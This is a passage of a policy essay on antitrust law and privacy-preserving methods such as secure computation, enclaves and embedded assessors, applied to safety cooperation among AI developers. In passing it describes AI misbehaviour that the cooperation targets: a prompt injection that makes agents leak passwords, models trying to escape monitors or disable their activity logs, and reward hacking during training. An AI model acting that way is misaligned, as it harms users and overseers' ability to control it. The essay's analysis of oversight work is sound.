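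B could do little with a finding that A is careless. It could presumably tell A, but none of the nine permitted uses obviously lets B tell the other members, publish a comparison or complain to a regulator. Those uses mostly help a recipient improve its own safety work.

B might even use the finding to justify lower standards. Some safety frameworks let a company take into account what rivals' models can already do. If A reports that its model gives useful help with a dangerous task, B could argue that releasing a similar model adds little risk. The agreement lets members use shared information to write internal safety policies, although the Forum would surely object that all nine permitted uses are meant to make AI safer.

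The larger obstacle is that none of the three categories obviously covers monitoring logs, release approvals or staff accounts, which a reviewer would need to check whether A follows its framework. Sharing is also voluntary, so A can leave out anything that makes it look bad. The agreement doesn't give peer reviewers a right to see anything, though it could supply them with good test material.

### Adversarial distillation

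According to press reports in April 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, which means copying a model without authorization by training another model on its outputs.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that copying a model is a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the copier then releases the copy openly, anyone can misuse it. Developers also have a commercial motive to prevent copying, because the copy competes with the original.

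Pooling information could make the copying easier to detect. Suppose a company opens 200 accounts with each of three developers and asks only a modest number of questions from each account. To each developer, these look like 200 ordinary customers. If the three compare payment details or the wording of the questions, they may find that all 600 accounts are connected.

But those accounts are customers, and information about customers is competitively sensitive. If the three developers agreed to refuse the company's business, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott. They would be safer if each received the warning and decided for itself. Distillation also fits awkwardly into the Forum's category of threats, which covers unauthorized access, because the copier may be a paying customer who has only broken the terms of service.

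Meserole told the subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export-control law, and that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". Two months after reports of the exchange, the members' lawyers were evidently still unsure what it could legally include.

### What the Forum has disclosed about results

In its February 2026 update, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. It had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. The May brief says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gives no examples.

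These claims may well be true, but they come from an organization that the members support, and nobody outside seems to have checked them. The contract isn't public, and neither are the number of items shared, how much each member contributed, or the penalty for misusing information or passing it on. The government's indicator program publishes such counts, which is how its inspector general could see that one participant supplied most of the material. Outsiders wouldn't know if one member of the Forum were doing nearly all the sharing.

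The Forum plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore sharing with governments. As of December 2026, none appears to have joined. Meserole calls the arrangement a "side agreement", so a newcomer might be able to sign it without joining the Forum. xAI would be an obvious candidate, since criminals can try the same jailbreaks on its models. Each newcomer increases the risk of a leak, but keeping competitors out of a useful safety exchange could create an antitrust problem.

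The May brief also argues that voluntary reporting suits near misses better than mandatory reporting, and that a developer shouldn't trigger a reporting duty just by warning others. That is reasonable, because members would share less if every warning could start an official inquiry. The drawback is that six companies could know about a pattern of near misses that no regulator had heard of.

### Sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down

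The agreement has no antitrust exemption, although the 2015 cybersecurity act probably covers some of the information exchanged under it while the act remains in force. Whether developers need more protection became a public dispute in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems. He called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS.

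Accounts of what the industry wanted differ. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Both accounts could describe the same request, since an exemption with a narrow purpose can still let companies do a wide range of things.

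The legal risk depends heavily on whether companies exchange a warning or agree on a delay. Suppose company A discovers that a hidden instruction on a web page can make its agents reveal passwords, and tells company B. Both fix their agents and keep competing. The exchange concerns a technical flaw and makes both companies' customers safer.

Now suppose A and B agree that neither will release a more capable agent before March. Their customers must wait, and neither company has to worry about losing them to the other. The agreement limits output, and courts may condemn it whatever the companies' motives.

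In a difficult case in between, A might tell B that it will hold back its next agent until it has fixed the flaw. The two haven't agreed on anything, but B now knows A's launch plans and may feel free to take its time. A could have warned B about the flaw without mentioning the delay. As Mondaq notes, A also doesn't need anyone's permission to delay its own product.

Safety is a weak defense for an agreement to slow down AI development. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. It argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a slowdown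 agreement by saying that racing is dangerous.

This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about the law. According to Claims Journal, Chris Lehane was talking about working with Anthropic and Google on safety when he said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. That position is sound for warnings and perhaps for joint testing, but it would be much harder to defend for an agreement on when to release models.

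### The Banks-Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had proposed an exemption two months before Amodei's essay. Their amendment to the annual defense bill, *SA 6561*, covers coordinated delay as well as information sharing, though press reports described it as a narrow measure to let AI companies share information.

The first part would let companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft of models by countries such as China. The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such a risk, though an insubstantial part of the exchange could serve another purpose.

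The proposal would also settle some of the doubt about distillation, because it counts large-scale querying to copy a model as unauthorized access. But it would protect information sharing about distillation only if the copying benefited China or another listed country, or created a substantial risk of another listed harm. Developers probably couldn't use it to shut out an American startup that copied a harmless chatbot.

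Under the second part, companies could coordinate to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI systems. They would first have to send the Attorney General a written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They wouldn't need the Attorney General's approval, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure. A few companies could therefore agree to hold back their products without telling their customers.

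The proposal has some safeguards. A recipient would lose its protection if it used the information for another purpose or lacked reasonable internal controls. The information-sharing part wouldn't permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it met the conditions. It could still be sued, and might have to hand over internal documents before a judge decided whether the exemption applied.

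Much of a peer review could qualify. The covered purposes include "evaluating" and "testing" risks, and "assistance" includes lending staff. B's engineers could examine A's logs to see whether A's monitors would catch a model trying to escape. They would have to avoid cost figures, such as the share of computing power that A uses for monitoring. A general check on whether A follows its own procedures would qualify only if the companies could tie it to one of the listed risks.

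### What happened to it in the defense bill

The sources conflict on whether the exemption got into the defense bill. A Bloomberg story of September 15, carried by Claims Journal, cited an unnamed person who said the proposal had been "folded into" the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year, but her headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, says only that they sought to add it.

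The official record supports the weaker version. According to the Congressional Record, Schiff submitted the amendment on July 13 for himself and Banks, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". This made the amendment available for later debate but didn't mean senators had accepted it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a vote to begin debate on the bill failed the next day. Senators wouldn't normally file an amendment to add something the bill already contained. Leading senators may have agreed privately to include it, which could explain the September reports.

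Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed adding a very similar exemption, which also covered coordinated delay, to the House version of the bill in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The House passed its version on July 22, but there is no clear sign that it included his amendment.

In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to attach rules on chip exports. The exemption was therefore not law at the start of December, and neither chamber appears to have voted for it. If it isn't in the final bill, its sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

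### The case against an exemption

Antitrust officials from both parties opposed special treatment for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the FTC, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from competitors. For example, if the largest developers agreed that every powerful new model needs six months of extra testing, they could live on sales of their existing models, but a startup with one unfinished model might run out of money. PYMNTS reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

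Lina Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and that AI companies are not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. He added that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

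Kanter's argument that the law already allows legitimate cooperation is convincing for warnings about jailbreaks and attackers, but it doesn't address the concern that the pace of development is itself the danger. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, and the less cautious company then leads the field. Each might be willing to slow down if it could rely on the others to do the same, but antitrust law stands in the way of the agreement they would need, and this is the best argument for an exemption.

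A better answer is that competitors shouldn't decide how fast the industry moves. A government could require the same testing of every developer, and voters could hold it responsible for the result. One of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November recommended regulation for this reason, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives. But the federal government wasn't offering such rules in 2026. President Trump opposed guardrails on AI, and Bloomberg judged in September that no AI proposal was likely to pass that year. People who consider the danger urgent may therefore prefer an imperfect agreement between companies to waiting for Congress.

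The Chamber asked its experts whether an agreement to slow down or coordinate new AI capabilities should get special protection. Most of those it quotes rejected a statutory exemption, and only one seemed open to it. The most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organization could work under existing law, and the industry is planning one.

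The Chamber, a business lobby group, chose the experts and published their answers without names or numbers, so the survey can't show what antitrust lawyers in general think. Several answers are more about safety cooperation as a whole than about the slowdown in the question. One expert addressed the slowdown directly and pointed out that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. But guidance can't overturn a Supreme Court decision, so it would be of little use to companies that want to agree on a delay.

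### The September lawsuit

A private lawsuit followed within days of the essay. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on September 21 that an antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is xAI's new name.) The plaintiffs want to make it a class action so they can sue on behalf of many subscribers.

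The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, but people can publicly support the same idea without having agreed to carry it out. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct by competitors isn't enough and that the complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. The plaintiffs could point to Lehane's statement that the companies had been working together for several weeks, although he was describing safety work, not a slowdown.

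Even a weak suit can be expensive if it gets past this stage, because the plaintiffs could then demand internal messages and perhaps records of what the companies exchanged through the Forum. A winning plaintiff in a federal antitrust case receives three times its damages. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $5, the companies would owe $150 million instead of $50 million.

### What a business review letter would protect against

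The Justice Department showed some interest in giving developers more certainty. In September, Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of its Antitrust Division, referred to the 2014 statement on cybersecurity while discussing possible guidance for AI safety. He also said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have issued any AI guidance since his remarks.

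Companies can also ask the Justice Department about a particular plan without waiting for general guidance. They describe the plan in writing, and the department may reply with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues advisory opinions through a similar procedure. In 2000, the department told a research institute for electric utilities that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange information on cybersecurity. The utilities had promised not to discuss prices or recommend particular suppliers.

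A favorable letter makes a suit by the Justice Department very unlikely if the companies disclosed everything relevant and keep to their plan. The department can still change its mind, but according to its rules, it has never brought a criminal case after a favorable letter based on full disclosure. It can also revise a letter, as it did in 2020 when it publicly updated its 2015 advice about patents to IEEE, an engineering standards body.

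State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue despite a letter, and the European Commission can bring a case under EU law. Judges may find the department's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. A letter also doesn't protect trade secrets, so it wouldn't help A if B's engineer took A's training method home.

An existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers another kind of protection. Companies can notify the government of a joint research venture, and courts must then judge it under the rule of reason. A successful plaintiff normally gets only actual damages instead of triple that amount. Joint research on safety tests might qualify, but an agreement on release dates almost certainly wouldn't.

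| Legal cover | Suit by the Justice Department | Suit by a state or private plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Unlikely if the conduct fits the guidance | Still possible; a court may find the guidance persuasive |
| Business review letter | Very unlikely if the companies keep to their plan | Still possible; a court may find the letter persuasive |
| Notice of a joint research venture | Possible, under the rule of reason | Possible, normally for actual damages only |
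| Banks-Schiff exemption | Fails if the companies prove they met the conditions | Federal claims and most state claims fail on the same proof |

The Forum probably couldn't get a letter for the exchange it already runs, because the department reviews only proposed conduct, but it could ask about admitting new companies. Developers could also ask about peer review before they start it, for example review by a clean team like the one that examined developer A's test. The developers would have to explain who the reviewers are, what they see and what goes into their one-page finding, and promise that each company will decide for itself when to release a model.

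The department publishes these requests and its replies, although companies can ask it to keep some supporting material confidential. A reply might take months. If the heads of safety at B and C later used a meeting about A's review to compare launch dates, the letter would no longer protect them.

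## Computing a joint result without handing over the data

MITRE, Agri Stats and a merger's clean team all hold other companies' confidential data, and those companies have to trust them to keep it secret. Cryptography can reduce the trust required by letting several companies compute a total or a ranking together while their individual figures stay hidden, even from whoever runs the calculation. Protected areas of computer chips can do a similar job for calculations that would be too slow with cryptography.

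### Three developers add up their incidents

Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 serious incidents with AI agents last year. They want to know the total, but none wants to reveal its own count. They can use secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that are useless until someone combines all of them. Secret sharing is a building block of secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of methods that let several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's inputs.

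The developers work modulo 100, meaning they keep only the last two digits of any sum, so 104 becomes 4. To split its count of 4 into three pieces, A picks two random numbers below 100, 61 and 22, then chooses 21 as the third so that the three add up to 104, or 4. B and C split their counts in the same way. Each developer then sends one piece to each of three organizations, called the holders.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Sum | Last two digits |
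|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 61 | 22 | 21 | 104 | 4 |
| Developer B | 35 | 48 | 24 | 107 | 7 |
| Developer C | 90 | 7 | 5 | 102 | 2 |
| Holder's sum | 186 | 77 | 50 | | |
| Last two digits | 86 | 77 | 50 | 213 | 13 |

Each holder adds up its three pieces and announces only the sum. The sums are 86, 77 and 50, which add up to 213. Keeping only the last two digits gives 13, the correct total of 4 + 7 + 2.

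Holder 1 has seen only the number 61 from A. A's other two pieces could add up to anything, so as far as holder 1 can tell, A's count could be any number from 0 to 99. Even if holders 1 and 2 shared their pieces, 61 and 22, they would know nothing about A's count without the third piece, so all three holders would have to collude to learn it.

The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. If the developers had 113 incidents in total, this calculation would also give 13. Real systems use much larger moduli, sometimes more than 150 digits long.

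Addition is easy because each holder can work alone. Multiplying two hidden numbers, or finding out which is larger, takes much longer because the holders have to send each other more disguised numbers. Cryptographers proved in the 1980s that such methods can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can, but designers try to keep the calculation small.

### Sugar beets and farm debts in Denmark

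Danish farmers used secure multiparty computation (MPC) in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beets. *Secure MPC goes live* describes the auction as the first large-scale practical use of the method. A farmer's bid showed how cheaply that farmer could grow beets, and Danisco, the country's only sugar producer, could have exploited this in later negotiations. Three servers, run by Danisco, the farmers' association and the researchers, computed the price at which supply met demand without revealing any bid.

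Another Danish system, from 2015, was for anonymized benchmarking. Many small and medium-sized banks had lent money to farmers who were deep in debt, and wanted to know which of these farmers ran their farms well. A consultancy had detailed accounts for thousands of farms but had to keep them confidential. The banks couldn't reveal who their customers were, and removing the names wouldn't have helped, because the consultancy could probably have recognized a farm from its figures.

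The Alexandra Institute, a Danish research organization, and the cryptography company Partisia built a prototype that split the data from both sides between two servers. The servers compared a bank customer's farm with the most efficient farms of the same type and sent a score only to that bank. A score of 80% meant the farm produced 80% of what it could have produced with the same labor, land and other resources, judging by the best farms.

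The database covered more than 7,000 farms. To keep the hidden calculation small, the consultancy first selected the 45 to 70 most efficient farms of each type on its own computer, where the data was not hidden. The servers then produced a score in about 25 seconds.

That time somewhat understates how long a secure run would take. The prototype's developers ran both servers themselves in one Amazon data center, although the method is secure only if two independent organizations run them. Servers farther apart would take longer to communicate, and the developers found that a tenfold increase in this delay tripled the running time. They also skipped a preparatory stage by reusing old random numbers, which isn't secure. They estimated that at the highest security level this stage would take about two minutes for each step of the calculation, though the servers could do it in advance. The prototype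 is good evidence that such benchmarking is practical, but the banks couldn't safely have used it as it was.

### Pay gaps in Boston

Employers in Boston have used MPC regularly since 2016. City officials had wanted better figures on how much less women and minorities earn, and many employers had promised to help. But both the employers and the outside organizations that might have held their payroll data worried about lawsuits if it got out, and the project stalled (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024, *PETs in Practice*).

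Boston University offered to build a system in which nobody would hold the data in readable form. An employer fills in a spreadsheet in a web browser, and the software disguises and splits the figures before sending them. The university runs the server. The Boston Women's Workforce Council works with the mayor's office and employers to close pay gaps. It analyzes only the combined figures, as it explains in *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*. Each employer also privately learns how it ranks against the others.

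The university and the council could still recover an employer's data if they colluded. Himmelsbach and colleagues argue that they would never do so, because both depend on their reputations and would risk legal liability. Employers still have to trust the two not to collude, but one careless or dishonest organization isn't enough to expose their data. The arrangement also helps against the demands for documents that worried the airlines, since neither organization alone has a readable payroll to hand over.

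The project took two years to launch, partly because the university spent so much time explaining the method to employers. Frontier AI developers would understand the mathematics sooner, but their lawyers might not understand it any faster than the employers did. The system is less flexible than an ordinary database. The council has to choose its questions before each round of data collection, which usually lasts about two weeks, and can't add any until the next round.

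The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organizations, about 11% of the area's workforce. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that women earned 12 cents less than men on the dollar, compared with 21 cents less in 2023, while the racial gap widened from 27 to 31 cents. The fall in the gender gap may partly reflect which employers chose to take part. Men's average performance pay also fell by 40%, and Neha Gondal, the sociologist who presented the results, said the data didn't show why. An analyst with the raw records could have checked whether a few large employers had cut bonuses or whether one had entered the wrong figures.

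Massachusetts now uses the same technology to collect wage data that a state law requires employers to submit, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*.

### Ten drug companies train models together

Competitors can also train a shared AI model without pooling their data. In the European project MELLODDY, ten pharmaceutical companies wanted to better predict how a molecule would behave in laboratory tests, such as whether it would block a certain protein. Each had decades of results but didn't want to show the others which molecules it was working on. Even showing which molecules at different companies were similar would have revealed too much, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*.

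The companies used federated learning. Each one trained a copy of the model on its own computers and sent the platform only the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers. The platform combined the changes from all ten companies and returned an improved model, and they repeated the process many times. They shared only the part of the model that learned general features of molecules, and each company kept private the part that predicted the results of its own tests, so competitors couldn't see what it was testing for. The changes can reveal something about the training data, so the platform had to protect them too.

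The project used more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules in more than 40,000 types of test. The project's preprint, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that all ten companies' models improved. On the project's own measure of relative improvement, the models got about 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive and about 2% better at predicting numerical results. A measure of how often a model can make a confident prediction rose by a median of 12%. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) reported an interim figure of 5.5% for that rise. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues call the improvements modest in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026).

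The gains were much larger for standard safety tests and for predicting how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, probably because companies run those tests in similar ways. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less.

Drug companies still seem to see some value in the approach. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models in return for training the models on those companies' data, and five companies are trying federated learning on antibodies and similar drugs.

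AI developers could use federated learning to build a shared jailbreak filter. Each would train it on attacks from its own users' conversations, and the finished filter would recognize attacks that only one of them had seen. They would all get a better safeguard without exchanging conversations, but they wouldn't learn whether any of them follows its safety framework.

### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

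MPC is far too slow to run a frontier model. The Danish prototype needed about 4,000 multiplications for each step of its calculation, but a large AI model needs billions for every word it generates. A secure enclave is much faster. It is a protected area of a computer chip that runs agreed code on data hidden from the machine's operator.

Suppose developer B wants to test developer A's unreleased model with secret questions about biological weapons. A won't hand over the model's weights, and B won't hand over the questions, which A could use for training. The two could proceed as follows:

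1. A and B agree on a test program and read its code.
2. They start the program in the enclave. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.
3. A and B check the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, A sends the enclave the key to its encrypted weights, and B sends the key to its encrypted questions.
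4. The enclave puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and releases only the score.

The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 relied on each company's promise not to keep the other's data. An enclave would make that promise much harder to break, and the companies might then also be willing to test unreleased models.

Researchers have tried this on a small scale. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. The nonprofit OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, using stand-ins for the secret model and questions. These trials support the basic idea, but they put no valuable secret at risk. A frontier model has to run on many chips at once, and testing an agent would require a simulated network and other tools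 inside the protected area. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have let a rival test an unreleased frontier model this way.

Enclaves also have weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. An attacker can use such keys to forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which A would have if the test ran in its own data center, so a neutral data center would be safer. The developers would again be relying on a third party, but that party would only have to guard a room, without reading anything or understanding AI.

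Releasing only a score can also hide flaws in the test. In the earlier clean-team example, an enclave running A's original test would have produced the misleading 1.5% with a valid signature. B would have known to ask for a larger computing budget only if it already suspected the problem.

### A limit based on perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models, based partly on a measure called perplexity. They would commit to staying within a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. He didn't say what the initial limit should be or when it might take effect (do Rosario, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes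 industry limits on AI development*, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

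Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The perplexities below follow from his figures if he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Future models from which he expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

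He acknowledged that competitors can see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that publication had a real downside for OpenAI. Other developers may be less willing to accept it.

A protocol could reveal only whether each developer is within the limit. Pachocki didn't propose this, so what follows is only an illustration.

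The developers would first need a common test text that none of them had used for training, since a model that has memorized a text predicts it well without being more capable. A neutral organization could write one and keep it secret. The developers would also have to allow for differences in how their models divide text into tokens, which they could do by comparing scores per character. Suppose A's model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.80, and B's model splits it into 200 longer tokens with an average of 0.95. B's model predicts the passage better despite its higher average per token, because its total is 200 × 0.95 = 190, or 0.19 per character, while A's is 250 × 0.80 = 200, or 0.20 per character.

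Each developer would then load its newest model into an enclave together with the secret text. Lower values mean a stronger model, so if the limit were 0.18 per character, a model would be within it as long as its value stayed above 0.18. The enclaves would report "within the limit" for both A and B, and neither developer would learn that B was ahead.

Even a yes/no answer can reveal information. A competitor that could repeat the check with any limit could halve the range of possible values each time, so five answers would narrow a value between 0.16 and 0.24 to a range 0.0025 wide. The developers would therefore have to fix the limit and the dates of the checks in advance. Competitors would still learn that a developer had a much stronger model when its answer changed to "over the limit". If only a few developers took part, a combined result could also reveal individual answers, as averages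 can.

Perplexity may also be a poor basis for a limit. Pachocki points out that it doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason before it answers, one of the biggest advances of recent years. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when perplexity stays the same, the scores of models anyone can download rise about half as fast on a general index of capabilities as those of the best such models overall. If this applied to frontier developers, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov isn't sure that it does. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right.

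The protocol would also do nothing about the antitrust risk of agreeing to a limit in the first place.

### False inputs and questions without a formula

Suppose A had entered 1 incident instead of 4 in the first example. The total would have been 10 instead of 13, and nobody could have noticed. Agri Stats and ORX could check the data they received, but a party that holds only meaningless pieces of the data can't. Software can reject impossible entries, such as a negative number of incidents, but it can't detect false entries that are plausible.

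Boston's employers have little reason to lie, because their rankings are private and a false entry would make an employer's own ranking less useful. An AI developer close to a limit has more reason to lie, because telling the truth might force it to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

With an enclave, A couldn't invent a perplexity, because the chip would compute it from the weights A loaded. But A could still load last year's model. Attestation can show which code ran and which weights it tested, but not whether A has a stronger model on other machines.

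A developer could also commit to its records before anyone asks to see them. Each month, A would publish a digital fingerprint of its incident log. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but the two would no longer match if A later changed an entry. An inspector could therefore confirm a year later that the log was the original and that it listed 4 incidents, not 1. A could still leave an incident out from the start, but it would have to do so before it knew what an inspector might look for.

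Other questions in a peer review can't be answered with a formula. Suppose A's monitoring system reports that a model has tried to switch off its own activity log, and an engineer decides within ten minutes that the cause was a software fault. A joint calculation could count those ten minutes towards an average response time, which would make A look good. But to find out whether the engineer was right, someone would have to read what the model did and ask the engineer why they closed the alert.

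## Outside assessors working inside AI developers

An embedded assessor, who works inside a developer on behalf of an outside organization, could ask the engineer that question. If one organization places assessors at several developers, it learns secrets from all of them, much as MITRE does from the airlines, but it can report its conclusions without revealing those secrets.

Until recently, outside testers usually got only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could do serious harm while only the developer's own staff are using it. The risk also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use.

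### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR and Transluce are nonprofit research groups, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. Their work mostly concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intended. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the main terms of the agreements.

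| Assessor | Task | Material it may use | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; flagged behavior | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model saved during training, records of what it did, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
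| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Findings, but none about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internals during training to find and fix faults | Internal models and systems | Some lessons and findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR decides what to look for within the selected training run. It may also do a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI haven't agreed on its scope. Transluce's work lasts six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027.

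Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check whether training rewarded models for undermining their controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, or if providing it isn't technically feasible. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

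OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. Transluce can also speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. If an employee OpenAI hasn't selected contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

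Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a colleague ignored several alerts just before a launch. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence, such as the alert records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

METR takes no payment for risk assessments. It is funded by donations, but developers give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Whether OpenAI pays the other three doesn't appear to be public. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

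### The promise of "employee-like" access

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Many researchers thought the November terms fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the staff's Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

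Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and decide much of what they investigated. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to speak to employees the company hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

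The critics are right about the promise. An OpenAI employee who wondered why a colleague had closed an alert could search Slack and might find a message saying that the launch was the next morning. An Apollo researcher who couldn't search Slack would have to guess whom to ask, and might need OpenAI's permission to ask them. But Slack messages also cover launch dates and customers, which OpenAI has good reason to hide from people who may later work at a competitor. OpenAI could let assessors search only the channels used for safety work, or have an employee run their searches while they watch.

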